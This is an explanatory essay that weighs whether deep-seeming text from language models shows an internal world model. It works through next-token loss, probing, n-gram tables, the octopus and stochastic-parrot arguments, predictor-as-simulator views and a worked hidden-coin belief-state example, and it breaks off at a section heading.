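# Does depth in language model text show that the model has an internal world model?

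## Next-token prediction and three meanings of "world model"

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, and it can then produce new text by making one prediction after another. Much of this text is ordinary, but a model may also write a paragraph on bereavement that a grieving reader finds wise, or identify from a list of symptoms the same illness a specialist would.

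When a physician explains a diagnosis well, listeners usually infer that the physician has a picture of the body and reasons from it. Researchers disagree about whether the same inference is justified for a language model. Training on text may have produced a structure inside the network that represents the things the text is about, which is roughly what people mean by a world model. Or the network may have learned a very large number of regularities in wording, and these may be enough to produce good explanations. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2025), describes a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing. They split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

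The question is hard to answer partly because people mean different things by "world model", and they can also mean different things by "only predicts the next word". Prediction is easier to define.

### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or oddly spelled word is split into several, as lecture notes from Columbia University's *COMS 4705* show with "beeaaaach". In the extreme, each character is a token. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, most of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

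In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a network predicting the word after "So long and thanks for". It might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program picks one of these words at random using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a sentence, and eventually an essay. Much cruder models can generate text the same way. An n-gram model, for example, gets its probabilities from a table of how often each token has followed each short run of tokens.

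Training needs a measure of error, which is called the loss. At a single position in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the cost is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Over a text of T predictions, the loss is the average:

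loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Suppose that all the training text consists of driving directions in one city. Each line names a starting corner and then lists moves, such as east, north, north, west. At each corner, the drivers choose at random among the open streets. A network that always gives 0.25 to each of the four directions has a loss of 1.39 nats per move. At a corner with only two open streets, a network that singles out those two can give 0.5 to each and have a loss of 0.69 nats, the lowest average loss possible, because the driver chooses at random. Telling corners apart therefore lowers the loss. But the loss depends only on the probability given to the actual move, not on how the network arrived at it. A network that followed the car on a map and a network that recognised familiar strings of moves would have the same loss if both gave 0.5 to each open street.

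During training, a program adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that define its function, in small steps that reduce the loss. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output, change with each input.

Developers first pretrain a language model on next-token prediction, using a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and other material. Developers then post-train the model using human ratings, worked examples or rewards. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, tool use, scientific reasoning and two other kinds of work, using an automatic check to score the outcomes, and then merged the versions into one. *Position* (2025), a paper on reasoning tests for language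 models, uses the common name "base" for a model that has had only pretraining.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Post-training on example answers often uses the same loss as pretraining, computed only on the answer's tokens. Before post-training began, the K2-Horizon team trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of text, which already included instruction-following examples and records of software agents at work. The claim that a model "was only trained to predict the next token" is accurate for a base model but imprecise for a chatbot, which developers may have rewarded for the outcome of a whole task.

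### Objective, behaviour and mechanism

The objective is the quantity that training reduces or increases, the behaviour is the output the network gives for each input, and the mechanism is the computation inside the network that produces this output. Arguments about world models often confuse the three. Someone who says that a model cannot have a picture of the world because it merely predicts tokens is inferring the mechanism from the objective, while someone who says that it must have one because its answer was expert is inferring the mechanism from the behaviour. Either conclusion might be right, but both need a further step in the argument.

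The philosophy paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a network's internal states are good or bad according to how well they help to model the training data, which ties them directly to the data and only indirectly to the world. The paper treats whether those states represent anything as a separate question. They might represent a world that is simpler than the real one and wrong in places, if that makes the data easier to learn. In the city of wandering drivers, a map on which every block has the same length would still predict moves well. The next-token objective is compatible with an accurate map, an inaccurate one, or no map at all.

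*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. In one pair, the first network evolved over many generations in Picbreeder, an open-ended search experiment, and drew a skull. The researchers trained the second by the usual method to draw the same skull. They also displayed the activity of each internal unit as a picture, which showed how each network built up the image. The evolved network had fairly clean, reusable parts, while the trained one had split single concepts into disconnected and tangled pieces. The comparison shows that even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour may not be enough to tell us how it works inside. However, these are toy networks,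 and the comparison does not tell us what a large language model is like inside.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point with tic-tac-toe. A program could look up each sequence of moves in a table and return the resulting board. It would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition therefore concerns what is inside a network, and they do not take perfect accuracy as proof of a world model.

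### Probes and interventions

Researchers look inside a network mainly with two tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. In the city, researchers would run the network on many lists of moves, record the activations after each move, and label each record with the corner where the car really was. They would train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, meaning it can only take weighted sums of the activations. If it were powerful enough to work out the corner from the list of moves by itself, researchers would learn little about the network from its success.

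A successful probe can still be misleading. The input may already contain the fact in a simple form, in which case the network did nothing to produce it. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether an equally simple function could read the fact directly from the input, and they suggest replacing the network's early layers with a randomly chosen function as a comparison. The fact may also be present in the activations without the rest of the computation using it. With enough activations, some weighted sum will often match some simple fact by chance.

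An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. The researchers change the activations, for instance so that the probe reads a different corner, and then run the remaining layers as usual. If those layers use the information, the predicted moves should shift to the streets open at the new corner, even though the input text is the same.

### Where the idea of a world model comes from

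Accounts of mental models usually start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which would let it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Similarly, an engineer can use a model to find out whether a bridge will hold without sending a train across it. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to this line of psychology, credits the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with an earlier version from 1896, in which a person reasons by forming a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it in the mind.

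For Craik, a model must have "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", but it need not look like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys and levers that combined oscillations of several frequencies into one, whose height at each moment closely matched the height of the tide. Predicting with such a device takes three steps: translating outside events into symbols or gear positions, getting from these to others by some process, and translating those back. Craik also accepted that every model breaks down somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates. The same steps can describe a language model, which turns text into activations, those into further activations, and the last of these into a prediction. But it models an outside process in Craik's sense only if its middle step works in the same way as that process, in the respects that are of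 interest. Having an input and an output is not enough, since a lookup table has both.

The idea has been in and out of favour since. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-built model. Such models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying "the world is its own best model". The term returned with machine learning, with several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the effects of a robot's actions.

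Some definitions of "world model" are broad enough to settle the question. *From Tokens to States* (2026) counts every language model that writes token by token as a world model, because it treats the text so far as the state of the world and each added token as a change of state. This definition is consistent, but an n-gram table also meets it, so it can't help determine whether a model's text reflects an internal model of the world. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets) to the most demanding case, a simulator that could calculate what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier.

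### Three senses, and one city

Andreas's scale sorts models by the questions they can answer. For experiments on language models, it is more convenient to sort claims by the test a network would have to pass. Three senses of "world model" cover most of what researchers have tested, and the city example can illustrate each one. In this example, the state is the corner where the car is now.

The weakest sense is an *encoded state*: a probe can read the current state from the activations, and the state has an effect on the output. Li and colleagues, who keep these as separate conditions, write the first as an equation. Let w be the actual situation of the car, α(w) the list of moves that describes how it got there, f₁ the part of the network up to the layer under study, and g the probe. Then the layer contains a model of the car's position if

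g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is simply the name of the corner. Networks are rarely exact, so in practice a good approximation has to do. Li and colleagues note that this leaves room for a network that relies partly on its model and partly on heuristics, local rules that work in many cases without representing the general principle. They also ask for less than Craik did, because their network need only represent where things stand now and need not try out actions.

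To have a *coherent model*, the network must also treat all histories that lead to the same state alike and tell different states apart. If "east, north" and "north, east" lead from the station to the same corner, the network must allow the same onward routes after both. Telling corners apart can take longer continuations. Two corners may both have streets open to the north and east, but the street north of one may come to a dead end after three blocks. A network that confused the two corners would make no mistake on the next move but would eventually give a route that continues past the dead end. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on this definition.

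A network can have an encoded state and still be incoherent. For example, a network might keep a running count of blocks travelled east and north, and use it to predict which streets are open. It might also have learned a heuristic that gives "west" almost no probability after "east, east, north", because in the training text those three moves mostly ended at corners where nobody could turn west. Suppose two routes lead to a corner where the street to the west is open, and only one of them ends with those moves. A probe reads the same corner after both routes, and an intervention on the count changes the predicted streets accordingly. But the network predicts "west" as a possible move after one route and gives it almost no probability after the other. Vafa and Chen's team found readable positions alongside incoherent predictions in networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes, though they used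 a probe without an intervention.

In principle, a table of every route would also satisfy the definition of a coherent model, as a table would for tic-tac-toe. But a model is unlikely to have learned such a table for a city. With three open streets at every corner, there are about 206 trillion routes of thirty moves from a single starting point, more than ten times the number of tokens in the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model.

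The strongest sense is a *transferable model*, which the network uses when it learns something new. Suppose someone trains the network further on forty routes, each labelled with whether the corner at the end floods in heavy rain. Flooding depends only on the corner, not on the route, so a network with a transferable model would give the same answer for any other route to the same corner. But forty examples also fit many other rules, such as that corners flood when the last two moves were both south. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when the data allow several. A network could be perfectly coherent in predicting moves and still be biased towards the rule about the last two moves, because further training changes the weights and need not build on the map.

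Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test. In the simplest version, they give every state a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a small sample, and repeat this with many labellings. They check whether inputs that share a state receive the same prediction each time, and whether inputs in different states often receive different ones. A network that predicted 0 for every input would pass the first check perfectly and fail the second. They don't measure accuracy on the remaining inputs, because a corner that was not in the sample could have either label.

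## The case that prediction can produce deep text without a world model

The next-token loss doesn't measure how a network reaches its probabilities, so some people conclude that enough text and a good error measure could produce writing as good as a chatbot's without any internal structure that represents the world. Others argue that a system with access only to text can't connect words to things, and that readers supply the meaning they find. People often treat these arguments as a single sceptical position, but they differ, and they contradict each other on one point.

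### A table without limits

The simplest version comes from ws27a, in *All of ws27a's Comments + Replies*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong. It starts from the n-gram model and its table of counts. If c is the run of tokens just before the gap and w is a candidate for the next token, then

p(w | c) = (number of times w followed c) / (number of times c occurred)

Usually c is only a few tokens long, but ws27a imagines letting both its length and the amount of training text grow without limit. ws27a argues that such a model could go "beyond even GPT", and that surface statistics are therefore "in principle" enough to imitate intelligence the way ChatGPT does.

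With unlimited text, a table of how often each token follows each context would predict as well as any possible system. Average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies, and the table's counts would converge on those frequencies. For example, unlimited text would contain a patient's exact list of symptoms many times, each time followed by what a specialist had written about it. Given that list, the table would return the specialists' answers in the right proportions, but nothing in it would represent the patient's body. Excellent text therefore does not logically imply that the system that produced it has a world model.

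But the specialists did have a mental model of the body, and the table only copies the results. The imaginary training text already contains good answers to every question anyone could type, so the only world models in this thought experiment are in the minds of the people who wrote that text.

No such table could exist, either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence, the number of possible contexts is

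50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

and each needs its own entry. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. All the pretraining text of the largest K2-Horizon model could fill at most 1.5 × 10¹³ entries.

This figure overstates how many contexts the table would need to cover, because most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish that nobody would type. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ contexts, over six million times the number of tokens in that training run, and estimating probabilities would require seeing each context many times. A question with a page of background has hundreds of tokens. Nearly every context that long is therefore new, so a system that responds well to one must be doing something other than looking it up.

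ws27a accepts this. Storing n-gram probabilities literally is "super poorly compressed", the same comment continues, and ChatGPT "clearly finds more efficient solutions", some of which will resemble world models. (In an earlier comment in the thread, ws27a had called the line between statistics and world models artificial.) So the argument establishes that deep text *could* come from a table, given infinite resources. Anyone who wants to show that a particular chatbot's text *does* come from something like a table needs a further premise, about how this chatbot gets its answers with a finite number of weights.

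### How far counting gets in practice

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the closest thing to ws27a's model that a computer could hold at the time. Even a table of five-token runs would take 28 terabytes for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, so they instead stored the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted by the tokens that come next. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. To predict a missing token, the program finds the longest run of tokens just before the gap that also appears in the stored text, then counts what followed that run there. The full collection came to 5 trillion tokens.

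The accuracy test used 360 billion tokens of reference text, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. The system correctly predicted 47 percent of the tokens in human writing, which is high for a method that only counts. A conventional five-token model predicted 29 percent. Accuracy rose above 75 percent where the match was at least 15 tokens long, but the median match was only six tokens. Even with 360 billion tokens to search, ordinary writing usually stops matching any recorded text after about six tokens, as the size of the table would lead one to expect.

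The system was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names such as "Trinity College" once the first letters were there. It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on knowing facts such as which college the person went to.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the system's predictions with those of Llama 2 70B, a neural network from Meta with 70 billion weights. The network's loss on the test text fell from about 1.54 to 1.37 nats, so the counts contained predictive information that the large network lacked. This gives the sceptics some support, because it shows that surface statistics can predict more than one might think. But in preliminary experiments the mixture seemed unhelpful for open-ended writing and sometimes harmful, because the counts occasionally gave a high probability to a completely irrelevant token, which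 sent the text off topic. Predicting single tokens well on average isn't enough for an essay, in which every token has to fit with the ones before.

### Tables, algorithms and what lies between

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, replied to ws27a under his own post and granted the argument "in a Chinese room style fashion". In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, and people outside believe the answers come from a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that following the instructions doesn't amount to understanding Chinese. The blogger philosophybear, in *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*, treats the instructions as, in effect, a lookup table and thinks the conclusion would change if the room used an internal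 model of how things relate. Searle would reject this, because he meant his argument to cover any program. But he was asking about understanding, and whether the room contains a table or a model matters a great deal when the question is about mechanism.

Nanda objects that tables and algorithms generalise differently. He also calls it a strong assumption that the training data are diverse enough for a table, and he holds that real networks contain algorithms. His example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Suppose a new story introduces a character called Velmora Quist, and each name is one token. A table built from older text has no entry for "Velmora", but a network with an induction head will predict "Quist" the next time "Velmora" appears, since the rule works for any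 pair of tokens.

This is a good reply to the claim that language models are tables, but much weaker evidence that they have world models. An induction head works just as well on random strings, and it represents nothing about Velmora Quist except which token came after her first name. A network could contain a huge number of such rules, some about repetition, some about grammar, and some about which symptoms tend to appear near which illnesses. By combining them, it could handle sentences that nobody has written before without encoding the state of whatever the text describes. Sceptics have a stronger case with this version than with the table, because it fits into finite weights and allows for new text. Researchers can also test it, since rules of this sort should fail somewhere, and ws27a expected them to fail in unfamiliar chess games, where the model would sooner or later suggest an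 illegal move.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to examine what text leaves out. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers, making convincing small talk. When a bear approaches, the other speaker asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it has encountered the words "bear" and "stick" only as signals.

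*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the story. Bender and Koller call the observable marks of language *form*, and they define *meaning* as the relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate. They argue that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, so a language model, which trains only on form, cannot grasp meaning.

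Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that Bender and Koller also conclude that a system of this kind can't even emulate understanding, so the octopus's replies would reveal that it doesn't understand. This prediction about behaviour conflicts with the case of the unlimited table, and a sceptic can't rely on both. If form offers no way to answer a new practical question, then a good answer to one is evidence that the system has something more than form. But if the statistics of form are enough for any answer, as ws27a holds, a good answer about the bear isn't evidence of anything more.

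So far the behaviour of chatbots has favoured ws27a, since today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the octopus argument could fairly reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and improvised weapons. But this reply implies that the octopus failed because it had too little text, which more text could solve. Chatbots have also had post-training. When developers reward a model for code that runs correctly, it gets some information from outside the text, which the octopus never did.

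The claim about understanding is harder to test, and much depends on how understanding is defined. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses a distinction from the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice between speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion, and linguistic meaning, which is the standing meaning of the words, whoever says them. A system without intentions has no speaker meaning, but it might still grasp some linguistic meaning, because part of that meaning lies in how words relate to other words. For example, if Lyon is south of Paris and Marseille is south of Lyon, then Marseille is south of Paris. Given enough sentences like these, a system could work out the relative positions of French cities.

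Relations among words don't determine which way round a map should go. If every text in the world exchanged "east" for "west" and "left" for "right", the sentences would fit together as well as before. Someone who has walked from one city to the next can tell which way round the map goes. But a mirror-image map still has the same relation-structure as the country, which is what Craik required of a model. The definitions of an encoded state, a coherent model and a transferable model also don't require a network to have seen a street. The octopus might therefore have a coherent model of the islands even if it understands nothing in Bender and Koller's sense.

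### Parrots and their readers

A year later, Bender and other colleagues gave the sceptical view its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the environmental impact and financial cost of large models and the biases in their poorly documented training data. In the passage that introduces the phrase, Bender and colleagues argue that language models stitch together sequences of linguistic forms from their training data, using probabilities of how these combine, "without any reference to meaning". They also argue that people can hardly help reading fluent text as the expression of somebody's thoughts, and so supply the meaning themselves.

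People attributed understanding to computer programs before language models existed. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. This reaction is called the Eliza effect. Bender (2026), an encyclopedic article in *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the effect and classes large language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

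Unlike the octopus and the table, this argument is about the reader who finds the text impressive. It is convincing for some kinds of text. A grieving reader may find a paragraph on bereavement wise because it is general enough to fit many losses and the reader's own memories make it specific. The feeling of depth would be real, but it would be poor evidence about what produced the paragraph. Readers contribute less to other kinds of text, such as a diagnosis, which is right or wrong whoever reads it, or a program, which either runs or fails. When a model's answers pass outside checks like these, the reader's contribution can't explain why they are correct, so a defender of the parrot view would have to go back to stored text or a large set of local rules.

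In 2021, the models' mistakes also gave the parrot comparison some support. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, wrote that the best models of the day were strikingly fluent but "invariably lapse" into a kind of incoherence that suggested they were mere parrots. They asked whether these lapses came from a permanent limit, and concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature". They knew of no decisive reason to think that such models could never understand language, but thought it far from obvious that they could. By 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* described models as almost never producing a sentence that is hard to understand. This weakens the argument from lapses but not the argument about readers, because fluent text is what produces the effect on them.

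Bender has kept to her position. In 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026), a summary of her June 2026 interview with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that she never meant "stochastic parrots" as an insult or as a label for all AI. She applies the phrase to language models, as systems that produce fluent patterns without understanding what they mean. Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (2026), a close reading of the 2021 paper, calls the comparison "increasingly contested" and reports that Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who described the survey of language specialists) published her own update the same year.

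The parrot passage accurately describes what goes into pretraining, but its account of the mechanism that comes out is a hypothesis. The 2021 paper reports no experiment on the inside of a network that would test it.

### What comparisons between expressions can teach

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn what programs do by reading source code, without ever seeing the code run. They themselves pointed out a problem with answering no. Programmers write tests into their code, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, the code contains clues about the values of expressions. Ordinary language contains similar clues, because speakers mostly try to say true things. A listener who hears "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" learns that the two descriptions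 refer to the same animal.

Merrill and colleagues ask how much a learner could get from such clues at best. They replace the text with an oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers whether any two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a given context κ.

oracle(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if value(e | κ) = value(e′ | κ), and 0 otherwise

The learner may ask an oracle any finite number of questions about an expression and must then store a representation of it. A separate procedure, which cannot query the oracle, takes two of these representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If the procedure is always right, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language.

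Comparing strings can be enough to build a coherent model, at least for a simple language and with an ideal source of clues. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. In their proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression, and stores the position of the first match. For both "2+6" and "5+3", it would stop at "8" and store the same number. Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when their values are equal. A coherent model must likewise match routes that lead to the same corner and distinguish routes that lead to different ones.

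The negative result concerns languages in which the value of an expression can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, identical except for a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number n and a function that returns True if n is less than m. The learner has to find out whether this function always has the same value as the word "True", which it does only if m is infinite. Suppose the learner tests many values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle replies "same value" each time. Those replies are consistent with an infinite m, but also with m = 1,001, where the two expressions differ from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner stores the same representations in both cases, so they lead to a mistake in one of the two languages. Testing larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to stop somewhere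 and m could be larger than every number it tested.

The proof is sound, but it requires emulation to be free of errors, even for numbers that nobody will ever write. It also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If programs contained only numbers up to a million, the learner could find the hidden number in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could run the programs but not see m would face the same obstacle as a learner who had only text, because they too would have tried only finitely many values of n.

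Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there, since a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Even so, the result limits how complete and exact a model a learner can get from text, not how well the learner can write. A system that compared every number in every book correctly, and made mistakes only with larger numbers, would fail this standard without any reader noticing.

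## The case that accurate prediction requires a model of the world

Most passages of ordinary writing soon include a string of words that nobody has written before, so a network with a finite number of weights can't predict them accurately from stored text alone. Some researchers conclude that it must learn a model of whatever produced the text.

The argument starts from the premise that text comes from processes in the world, as a chess record comes from a game and a doctor's notes come from an illness and an examination. What comes next in the text depends on those processes, so information about them improves prediction. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it favours internal structure that carries this information. A network that predicts text well enough should therefore contain some representation of the processes that produced the text.

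The example of drivers wandering a city suits this argument well, because knowing a driver's current corner is enough to predict the next move as well as the whole route would. Ordinary text is messier, and people have defended applying the argument to it in several ways.

### Detectives, professors and simulators

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023. In Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks the listener to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argues that predicting that word better requires understanding the book better. He calls text "a projection of the world" and holds that a network learns a representation of the process that produced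 the text. The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

Suppose the novel has twelve characters. A network that gives each name the same probability has a loss of ln 12, or 2.48 nats, on the culprit's name. It could lower that loss without tracking the plot, because culprits in detective novels tend to be people the reader has met but does not suspect. If rules like this narrow the candidates to four equally likely names, the loss falls to 1.39 nats. A network that used the clues to give the right name a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.11 nats. Solving the mystery therefore lowers the loss, but so does knowing the genre, which is probably easier to learn.

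Sutskever also had an experimental result in mind. Before GPT-1, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, even though nobody had labelled the reviews for this. A reviewer's opinion influences thousands of later characters, so tracking it helps the network predict them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, points out that predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A reader who wants to predict the primes from the product has to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a person can make a slip of the tongue without knowing why, but a predictor would have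 to know the speaker well enough to expect it. The objective of imitating people therefore doesn't itself limit a network to human ability.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a later version of the argument. In its example, a student asks a physics professor a new question, the professor thinks in silence before answering, and the transcript goes straight from the question to the answer. A network that could predict the answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

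It is hard to dispute that a network must model the world if it predicts text accurately. But we can't infer how well a trained network does a task from how difficult the task is. Given the product of two large primes, a network can spread its probability over many plausible numbers and incur a high loss. It can also write a sound answer to a physics question without having given much probability to the professor's actual words.

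The pseudonymous writer janus compares a text predictor to the laws of physics. In this picture, the network has learned rules for how texts unfold, and the prompt supplies the starting conditions. The learned rules can continue a text about a situation that no training document describes, just as the laws of physics apply to arrangements of matter that have never existed. The characters in the text are separate from the network, as people are separate from the laws of physics. A network that continues a conversation with a fool should give foolish answers, so a wrong answer may reflect the character rather than what the network has learned.

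janus calls such a network a simulator, which readers can easily take to mean that it holds a small running copy of the Earth. The claim is more modest than that. What moves forward from step to step is the text, and the network supplies the rule for each step. An n-gram table does the same with a worse rule. The comparison explains how a network might handle new situations, but it leaves open whether the rule makes use of an internal picture of the situation.

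### Prediction as a job

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that critics who call language models "just next-token predictors" confuse the process that built a system with the way the system works. His February 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares language models with people. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction but left much of the detail to learning. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations. AI companies likewise chose a learning method that trains a network to predict the next token.

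Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Similarly, a child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who adds two numbers is just adding. Alexander argues that a language model's internal computation need not look like guessing at words either. He cites a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks, which found an elaborate geometric calculation.

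This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that a network has no world model. It gives much less support to the conclusion that a network does have one, and Alexander says only that the inside of an AI "probably" looks like a world model. Training can also produce shortcuts. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them, and the network became more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included one. Training rewarded the use of the ruler because it carried information about the diagnosis, as the third step of the argument says, but learning to use rulers did not teach the network about skin.

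The argument requires an exact account of the information that the best possible predictor would use. Mathematics can provide one for simple processes.

### A hidden coin

Suppose a machine holds two coins. Coin A lands heads 90 percent of the time and coin B 10 percent. The machine is equally likely to start with either coin. At each step, it tosses the current coin, prints H or T, and then switches to the other coin with probability 0.1. Someone who reads the printout never sees which coin is in use.

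A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the possible hidden states, given what it has seen. Here one number is enough: b, the probability that the next toss uses coin A. The chance of heads is then

P(heads) = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

which is 0.5 at the start, when b is 0.5.

Each toss changes b in two stages. The result is evidence about the coin that produced it, so the predictor first applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If p is the probability that this toss used coin A, then

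after heads: p = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

after tails: p = 0.1b / (0.1b + 0.9(1 − b))

The machine may then switch coins, so the new value of b is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

Suppose the first toss is heads. Then p is 0.9, and b becomes 0.82. If the second toss is tails, p falls to 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.162), or about 0.336, and b becomes about 0.369. The chance of heads on the third toss is therefore 0.395. If tails had come first and heads second, the same calculation would give 0.605.

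Both printouts contain one head and one tail, so a predictor that only counted them would give heads a probability of 0.5 after either one. Its average loss on the third toss would be 0.693 nats, compared with 0.671 for the ideal predictor. Order matters because the machine has had more chances to switch since the older toss. The latest toss alone isn't enough either, because the chance of heads after two tails is 0.195, about half the chance after heads and then tails.

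The machine only has to store which of two coins it is holding, while the predictor needs a value of b, which is different for every different printout. This is a precise example of Yudkowsky's point that predicting an output can demand more than producing it. A good predictor must both learn the machine's fixed rules and keep working out the machine's current condition from the printout.

In the city, each line names the starting corner, so an ideal predictor's belief state always puts all the probability on the car's current corner. If the lines left out the starting corner, the predictor would begin with some probability on every corner and narrow them down as it processed the moves. An encoded state in the usual sense is the special case of a belief state in which the text fully determines the true state.

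In the coin example, older tosses matter less and less, so a table with an entry for each possible sequence of the last ten tosses would predict almost as well as the ideal predictor. The table would need 1,024 entries, while the formula needs one number. The mathematics doesn't settle whether a trained network works more like the table or the formula, so answering that requires examining the network's activations.

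### A fractal in the activations

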